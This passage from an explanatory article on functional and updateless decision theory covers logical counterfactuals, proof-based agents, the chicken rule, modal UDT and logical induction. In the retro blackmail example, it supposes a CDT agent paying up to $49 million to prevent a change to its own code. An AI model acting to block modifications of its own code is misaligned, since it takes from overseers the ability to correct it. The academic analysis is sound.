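As a simple repair, the agent could evaluate the baseline act under the isomorphism too, instead of accepting CDT's estimate. Going to a city would then be worth nothing, and taking both boxes against a perfect simulation would be worth $1,000. The repaired rule is very close to FDT with policies, plus a method for drawing the graph. An arrow goes from the agent's output to another process only if the agent has found a likely isomorphism between them.

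That would count as FDT in the broad sense that MIRI's researchers gave the name, but it would differ from the theory in the 2017 paper, which requires a graph that accurately describes what depends on the agent's output. Under the p-FDT proposal, agents who are better or worse at finding isomorphisms "will legitimately decide differently". Two agents could face the same predictor with the same payoffs, and one could take one box while the other takes both, without either making a mistake.

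## Attempts to define logical counterfactuals, and where their verdicts differ

Pragmatic FDT tries to do without a theory of logical counterfactuals. Earlier researchers mostly tried to build one, usually while working on updateless decision theory (UDT). The Arbital formula for FDT leaves the operator ▷ undefined, and a general definition of logical counterfactuals would complete it.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the underlying difficulty. Traditional models of rational action put the agent outside its environment and treat the outcome as a known function of its action, so the agent can compare two actions by putting each into the function. An agent that is part of its environment has no such function. If the world is a program and the agent is a piece of it, the program runs in only one way, and the agent takes only one action.

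### Agent Simulates Predictor

Most of the proposals recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs the agent's own code. They give different recommendations in a variant devised by the computer scientist Gary Drescher, which LessWrong users have discussed since 2011 under the name Agent Simulates Predictor.

In this variant, the predictor has less computing power than the agent and can't simulate it, but she understands its decision procedure well enough to predict its choice. The agent can simulate her, so it can learn her prediction before choosing. Whatever she predicted, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. An agent that reasons this way takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation might have taken one box and got $1,000,000.

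Equation (4) can give either verdict, depending on whether the graph has an arrow from the agent's output to the prediction. A definition of logical counterfactuals should determine whether the arrow belongs there.

### Acting on what the agent can prove

The first precise proposals replaced the graph with mathematical proof. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, described one in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The world is a program U, and the agent is a program A that runs inside U and has the source code of both. For each action *a*, the agent looks for a proof that if A returns *a*, then U returns *u*, for some utility *u*. It takes the action with the highest *u*.

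The "if" here is the ordinary conditional of logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So every such conditional about an action the agent doesn't take is true. This can lead the agent to choose badly, as in the five-and-ten problem.

In this problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how an agent that searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, could take the $5. The argument relies on Löb's theorem: if one can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true", one can prove *p*.

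1. From the source code of U, one can prove that if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5. The agent finds this proof.
2. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes the $5.
3. Then it is also provable that the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. A conditional with a false first part is true, so it is provable that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0.
5. If the agent finds that proof before it finds the proof that taking the $10 yields $10, it compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
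6. So if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, then the agent does take the $5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the agent takes the $5.
7. Peano arithmetic proves only truths, so the agent takes the $5.

The sentence the agent proved, "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", is true because the agent leaves the $10 behind, and the agent leaves the $10 behind because it found the proof. Researchers call such sentences spurious counterfactuals.

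The argument doesn't apply to every agent. Step 5 requires the agent to know the order in which it searches for proofs. If all agents could take that step, the same reasoning would also prove that they take the $10, which is a contradiction.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev's procedure includes a safeguard that Vladimir Nesov had suggested. The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. This would make the proved statement false, so no such proof exists in a sound system (one that proves only truths). The rule became known as "playing chicken with the universe".

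With the chicken rule, Slepnev can prove that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. In his program, U fills box B if A returns "one-box", and this code alone is enough to prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. If the agent could also prove that one-boxing yields $42, the two results for one-boxing would contradict each other, so it could prove that it doesn't one-box. The chicken rule would then make it one-box, so it would have proved something false. A sound system therefore proves no spurious results for either action, and the agent compares the right amounts.

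Readers suggested simpler ways to exclude spurious counterfactuals. One was to ignore a conditional if its shortest proof works by disproving the "if" part. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by changing the proof system to make some proofs longer. Another was to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action was impossible. That works only if all copies of the agent randomise together, which Slepnev thought unrealistic in problems like the prisoner's dilemma.

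Benson-Tilsen later proved that, for a simple class of agents, something like the chicken rule is unavoidable. His agent tries possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. The only search order that guarantees the best choice starts, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any that could occur.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that first tries to prove that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $0 ends up with $5. If it first tries to prove that each action yields $10, it takes the $10. Starting with the highest payoff has the same effect as the chicken rule, because if the agent could prove that it won't take an action, it could also prove that the action leads to the highest payoff, which would be a reason to take it.

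Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with this, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The procedure also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a proof exists.

This proposal has no dependency graph and doesn't use the "do" operation, so it isn't FDT in the sense of equation (4). It still belongs to the family, because the agent reasons by supposing that its own program returns a certain output.

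### UDT as a one-player game

Slepnev later proposed a simpler model that avoids impossible suppositions. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it 2014) uses a standard tool from game theory, a tree in which each path from the root to a leaf is one way events could unfold. Chance determines what happens at some branching points, and the player chooses at others. The player must follow the same rule at all choice points they can't tell apart. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated from the root.

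In Newcomb's problem with a simulation, the tree has two choice points, one for the simulated agent and one for the real agent. They look the same from the inside, so they form one group. Suppose the player takes one box with probability *q* at each. Box B is then full with probability *q*, and the player also takes the $1,000 with probability 1 − *q*. The expected payoff is

*q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000,

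which is highest when *q* is 1, so the player one-boxes. No supposition here is impossible, because the model treats every strategy as open to the player.

The agent in this model also pays the $100 in counterfactual mugging. The model solves Dai's coordination problem, in which copies of an agent receive different inputs, by treating all the copies as a single player who moves several times.

Demski uses this model to explain in what sense FDT is supposed to do better than its rivals. He judges a strategy by its expected utility from the root of the tree. CDT, unlike UDT, also requires the strategy to be best from each later point onwards. He thinks such trees can't represent an "unfair" problem, so the comparison needs no separate definition of fairness.

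However, the modeler has to decide how to draw the tree. Slepnev gives the player a choice point inside the predictor because the predictor simulates the player. If the predictor only looked up the player's nationality, most people would represent her with a chance point, and the player would two-box. If she used a rough model of the player's reasoning, the tree wouldn't determine which kind of point is correct. The tree therefore contains the same information as a dependency graph, and Slepnev's model takes that information as given, as equation (4) does.

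The model also assumes that the player knows all the relevant mathematics. Slepnev's example is counterfactual mugging with a "logical coin", where the predictor uses as its coin a mathematical fact that the player could check by a long calculation. He thinks paying is probably still right, but the tree has too little detail to show it. He says the model can't represent Agent Simulates Predictor, because that problem is about what the agent has calculated so far.

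If FDT is a family of theories, the game-tree model is a member, because it selects policies and treats all instances of the agent as choosing together. One could translate many of its trees into a policy version of equation (4) by drawing an arrow from the agent's policy to every choice point.

### Policy selection is not enough

Soares and Fallenstein use two blackmail cases to show that choosing policies and using logical counterfactuals solve different problems. In the first case, a researcher who has an AI agent's source code can release a virus that will cost her and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million to deactivate it. She releases the virus only if she is confident that the agent will pay.

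When a CDT agent discovers the virus, it pays, because paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher knows this, so she releases the virus. An updateless version of CDT compares whole policies. If its policy is to refuse, she never releases the virus, so the agent adopts that policy and loses nothing.

The second case, retro blackmail, is the same except that the researcher bases her prediction on a copy of the agent's original code, which she obtained earlier. The agent's present choice has no physical effect on that copy, so updateless CDT treats the prediction as fixed and pays. A CDT agent that expected the blackmail might spend up to $49 million to prevent a change to its code that would make it refuse, since it believes the researcher would blackmail it anyway. The agent can see the advantage of refusing only if it supposes that the researcher's copy would refuse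 too.

Soares and Fallenstein tried two ways of formalising that supposition, and also presented both in a shorter paper on counterpossibles. One uses a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm. It is very close to the policy version of equation (4), which Yudkowsky and Soares later preferred.

To show why the graph is hard to draw, they describe an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Mutual cooperation pays each player $2 and mutual defection $1, while a lone defector gets $3 and a lone cooperator nothing. If the graph has an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's choice, cooperating is worth 0.8 × $2 = $1.60 and defecting 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $3 = $1.40, so the agent cooperates. Without the arrow, it defects. Finding exact copies of the algorithm would not justify the arrow, because the opponent isn't one.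 They knew of no way to produce such a graph from a description of the world in terms of molecules.

Their second attempt uses proofs. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the available policies and stops at the first one that provably leads to that outcome. In retro blackmail, the best outcome is losing nothing. There is no proof that paying leads to it, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. There is a proof for refusing, because the researcher's copy runs the same program and would also refuse, so the agent refuses. It doesn't have to find the copy first, because finding the copy is part of the proof.

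The proof-based method handles the agent's own choices well but can fail when used to evaluate another program. For example, suppose a program always outputs "Low" in a world where "High" yields 3, "Med" yields 2 and "Low" yields 1. One can prove that this program doesn't output "Med", and therefore also that if it did, it would get 3. The method may then select "Med" as the program's best option. An agent evaluating itself avoids this problem because it would adopt any policy it could prove it doesn't adopt, and adopting the policy would contradict the proof.

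This failure matters if FDT is meant to be a general theory of rational choice. Philosophers want such a theory to determine what people should do even when they don't follow it, and those are the cases where the method can go wrong.

The method also requires that policies lead to outcomes with certainty. If they do so only with some probability, there may be no proof that any policy leads to any particular outcome. The natural fix is to calculate expected utility conditional on the program outputting a given policy. As with EDT, this does not specify what to do when that condition has probability zero.

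Soares and Fallenstein describe another failure, in a game that Slepnev devised. A person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person writes 9, expecting the agent to predict this. The agent predicts it, so its best reply is 1, and the better predictor does worse, as in Agent Simulates Predictor.

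### Provability logic

Researchers had meanwhile found that they could often study proof-based agents using provability logic, in which □*p* means "*p* is provable in Peano arithmetic", without searching for proofs. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used this logic in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* to design programs that read each other's source code before playing.

The simplest of these, FairBot, which Yudkowsky describes on Arbital, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. If it is provable that both cooperate, each finds the proof and cooperates. By Löb's theorem, it follows that their cooperation is provable, so they do cooperate. The same theorem causes the failure in the five-and-ten problem. The programs don't need identical code, and they never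 cooperate with an opponent that defects.

By early 2015, Slepnev had restated proof-based UDT in the same logic, as modal UDT. The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) gives a simple example. An agent has two actions, and the world pays 10 for the first and 5 for the second. The agent takes the first action if it can prove that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes the second. Let A be the statement that the agent takes the first action and U the statement that the world pays 10. The two programs then become two formulas:

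- U ↔ A
- A ↔ □(A → U)

Replacing U with A in the second formula gives A ↔ □(A → A). "If A, then A" is always provable, so A is true, and the agent takes the first action and gets 10.

If the world instead pays 10 for the second action, U is equivalent to "not A", and the second formula becomes A ↔ □(not A). Its solution is that A is equivalent to "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This makes A false, so the agent takes the second action and again gets 10. This version doesn't need the chicken rule. A computer can solve such formulas, which makes modal UDT unusually definite, and two people who write down the same formulas must get the same verdict.

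Modal UDT is again a member of the family that doesn't fit equation (4), because it has no graph.

### What modal UDT can and can't achieve

Provability logic also made it possible to define fairness precisely. A decision problem is "provably extensional" if one can prove that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. Benja Fallenstein proved that for every such problem, there is a true statement that lets modal UDT obtain the best available outcome when it is added to the axioms.

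The theorem is weaker than it sounds because, in the original proof, the added statement lists which action leads to which outcome. A later improvement replaced this list with a sufficiently strong statement that arithmetic is consistent, which doesn't mention the particular problem. But no single statement of this kind is strong enough for every problem.

Fallenstein also proved that no single modal decision theory does best on all provably extensional problems. The proof formalizes an argument by the LessWrong user drnickbone. For any theory T, one can construct a problem that computes what T would do in it, then gives the second-best outcome to anyone who does the same and the best outcome to everyone else. A simple rival that always picks a different action therefore does better than T. An objector replied that the problem only shows the advantage of being able to calculate for longer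 than T.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss almost the same game in the 2017 paper and regard it as unfair. The game is fair by the formal definition, since only the agent's action matters. The definition therefore doesn't capture the kind of fairness they had in mind.

A further impossibility result concerns predictors who rely on proofs instead of running the agent. Consider two worlds, in which the agent can do *a* or *b*:

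- In World 1, the outcome is good exactly when it is provable that the agent does *a*.
- In World 2, the outcome is good exactly when it is provable that the agent does *b*.

An agent that always does *a* succeeds in World 1, and one that always does *b* succeeds in World 2. No modal decision theory succeeds in both, even though each one knows which world it is in.

Such a theory decides only by checking which statements are provable. It can succeed in both worlds only if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does *a* in World 1 and *b* in World 2. If arithmetic were inconsistent, every statement would be provable, so every check would return "yes" and the agent would do the same thing in both worlds. This argument can be carried out within Peano arithmetic, so a proof that the agent acts differently in the two worlds would yield a proof that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness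 theorem, Peano arithmetic contains no such proof if it is consistent, so the theory cannot succeed in both worlds.

The result doesn't rule out every definition of logical counterfactuals, only those that an agent could apply purely by checking what is provable.

### Proof-based agents and the weaker predictor

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015), a post by the forum user orthonormal, formalizes Agent Simulates Predictor and proves what a proof-based agent does. In both of the cases it compares, one party can search through all proofs in Peano arithmetic, while the other can examine only proofs up to a certain length but works in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to show that Peano arithmetic is sound.

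In the first case, the predictor searches all of Peano arithmetic, and the agent runs the limited search in ZFC. The agent can prove that one-boxing is equivalent to the predictor finding a proof that the agent one-boxes, so it can prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. It can't prove a better result for either action, so it one-boxes. The predictor finds the proof and fills the box.

In the second case, the agent has more computing power than the predictor, and it can establish what she does by following her calculation step by step. If she fills box B, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. If she leaves it empty, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,000 and can't prove that any action yields more. The agent takes both boxes either way. The predictor can prove this quickly, so she leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000.

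A commenter noted that the agent in the second case doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent is arguably right to two-box. The commenter still found the result worrying. The agent proves that one-boxing would yield nothing, but not that it would yield $1,000,000. Proving both or neither would be less surprising.

A participant in the discussion of Slepnev's 2011 model had already classed Agent Simulates Predictor as slightly "unfair", along with prisoner's dilemmas between asymmetrical players. The participant thought proof-based UDT gave a good account only of problems where the consequences of each action are easy to prove. Demski regards the two-boxing verdict as a formal version of MacAskill's worry about FDT.

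### Conditioning with logical induction

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, an alternative to proof. The method runs a market where programs called traders buy and sell mathematical sentences, and the price of each sentence is its probability. Prices adjust so that no trader in a large class can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The market can reach sensible probabilities for many sentences long before anyone proves or disproves them.

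An agent can use these probabilities to calculate expected utility conditional on the sentence "my algorithm outputs *a*". This is a form of the evidential FDT that the 2017 paper mentions in a footnote. Demski calls the result a "logically uncertain evidential conditional". It gives FDT's verdict in some problems but not all.

It works while the agent is still uncertain about its choice and believes that the prediction will match it. If the agent becomes sure that it won't take an action, it has to condition on something whose probability is zero or close to zero. Benson-Tilsen had anticipated this trouble for probabilistic versions of UDT. The obvious equivalent of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action whose probability is zero. He noted that in an earlier framework for logical probabilities, this might only raise the probability from zero to something infinitely small.

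Agent Simulates Predictor causes a different failure. Once the market has enough time to simulate the predictor, it assigns her prediction a probability of 1. Conditioning on the agent's output no longer changes that probability, so two-boxing looks $1,000 better than one-boxing.

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes that the agent choose a policy using the probabilities given by the market's prices at an early stage, before the market has simulated the predictor. The agent then follows that policy whatever it later calculates. This extends updatelessness from what the agent observes to what it works out mathematically.

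How early the stage should be makes a difference, as some illustrative figures show:

| What the market believes | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Very early: a 50% chance that box B is full, whatever the policy | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Early: a 70% chance that the prediction matches the policy | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| Late: box B is certainly empty | $0 | $1,000 |

The agent one-boxes only at the middle stage. The very early market doesn't yet reflect the tendency of predictions to match policies, and the late market includes information that the agent should ignore. Demski asked whether there is a principled way to avoid the chaos of the early market without including that information, but he had no answer. He called policy selection "just a dirty trick" that offers no insight, even though it gets Agent Simulates Predictor right.

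A related proposal, *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, aims for something other than an evidential conditional. It gives the traders a possible action as an extra input, so the market produces a separate forecast of the world for each action, and the agent chooses by comparing the forecasts. But experience can directly test only the forecast for the action the agent takes, so the others depend on how well the traders generalise.

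None of these methods contains a graph, so they count as FDT only if FDT is a family of theories. Equation (4) could reproduce the conditioning only if it used the kind of graph that accommodates Dai's approach.

### Forgetting instead of supposing the impossible

Chris Leong, who had started the 2018 thread about FDT, proposed an informal alternative in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019). Leong would replace a function *f* with a similar function that really does have the output being considered, rather than suppose that *f* has an output it doesn't have. Leong would make the same replacement in every process linked to the agent. The resulting scenarios are all consistent, and the agent forgets any information about itself that would rule them out.

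This makes the five-and-ten problem easy. An agent that knows it maximises utility can deduce that it takes the $10, which leaves nothing to decide. If it forgets that it maximises utility, it can consider every strategy of taking the $5 with probability *p* and the $10 otherwise. The expected payoff is $10 − *p* × $5, which is highest when *p* is zero. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as if it had forgotten.

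In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent also forgets that it has seen a full box. It then compares agents who take one box and find $1,000,000 with agents who take both and find only $1,000. The agent would likewise take one box in Agent Simulates Predictor if it forgot the result of its simulation, since a calculated prediction plays the same role as a visible one.

An agent that forgets too much can't compare its options. Suppose one-boxers will next be offered a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers a choice between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets that it maximises utility, it no longer knows which later offer it would accept, so neither one-boxing nor two-boxing has a definite value. Leong suggests comparing policies that cover all three choices.

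The proposal doesn't specify how similar the replacement function has to be, or which processes are linked to the agent. It resembles FDT′, which Yudkowsky and Soares rejected, but it also changes the function inside the predictor. Equation (4) keeps the function and changes its output, so the proposal isn't FDT as that equation defines it. It belongs to the family if the family includes theories that replace the agent's function everywhere at once.

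### The verdicts compared

| Proposal | Agent Simulates Predictor | FDT by equation (4)? | FDT on the family reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-based UDT | Two-box, in the formal version | No | Yes |
| One-player game tree | Can't represent the problem | No | Yes |
| Graph with a node for the algorithm | Depends on the graph | Yes, in its policy version | Yes |
| Conditioning with a late-stage market | Two-box | Only with a special graph | Yes, as evidential FDT |
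| Policy selection with an early-stage market | One-box, if the stage is right | No | Yes |
| Forgetting | One-box, if the agent forgets the prediction | No | Arguably |

The two-boxing verdicts in the table come from disagreement about which mathematical facts to hold fixed, not about how the predictor works. A proof-based agent and an early-stage policy selector could have the same description of the predictor's program and still choose differently. Equation (4) doesn't specify which facts to hold fixed, so whoever draws the graph has to decide.

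There is no accepted general definition of logical counterfactuals. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein were unsure whether a satisfactory one existed, or even whether the questions it would answer were meaningful. The July 2026 proposal for pragmatic FDT was still designed to work around the lack of a definition.

The theorems about modal UDT also rule out one test of a correct definition, that agents using it win every fair problem. For every modal theory there is a problem, fair by the formal definition, in which a simpler agent ends up richer. This matters because FDT's supporters usually defend a verdict by pointing out that agents who follow it end up richer. The researchers have not agreed on another test.
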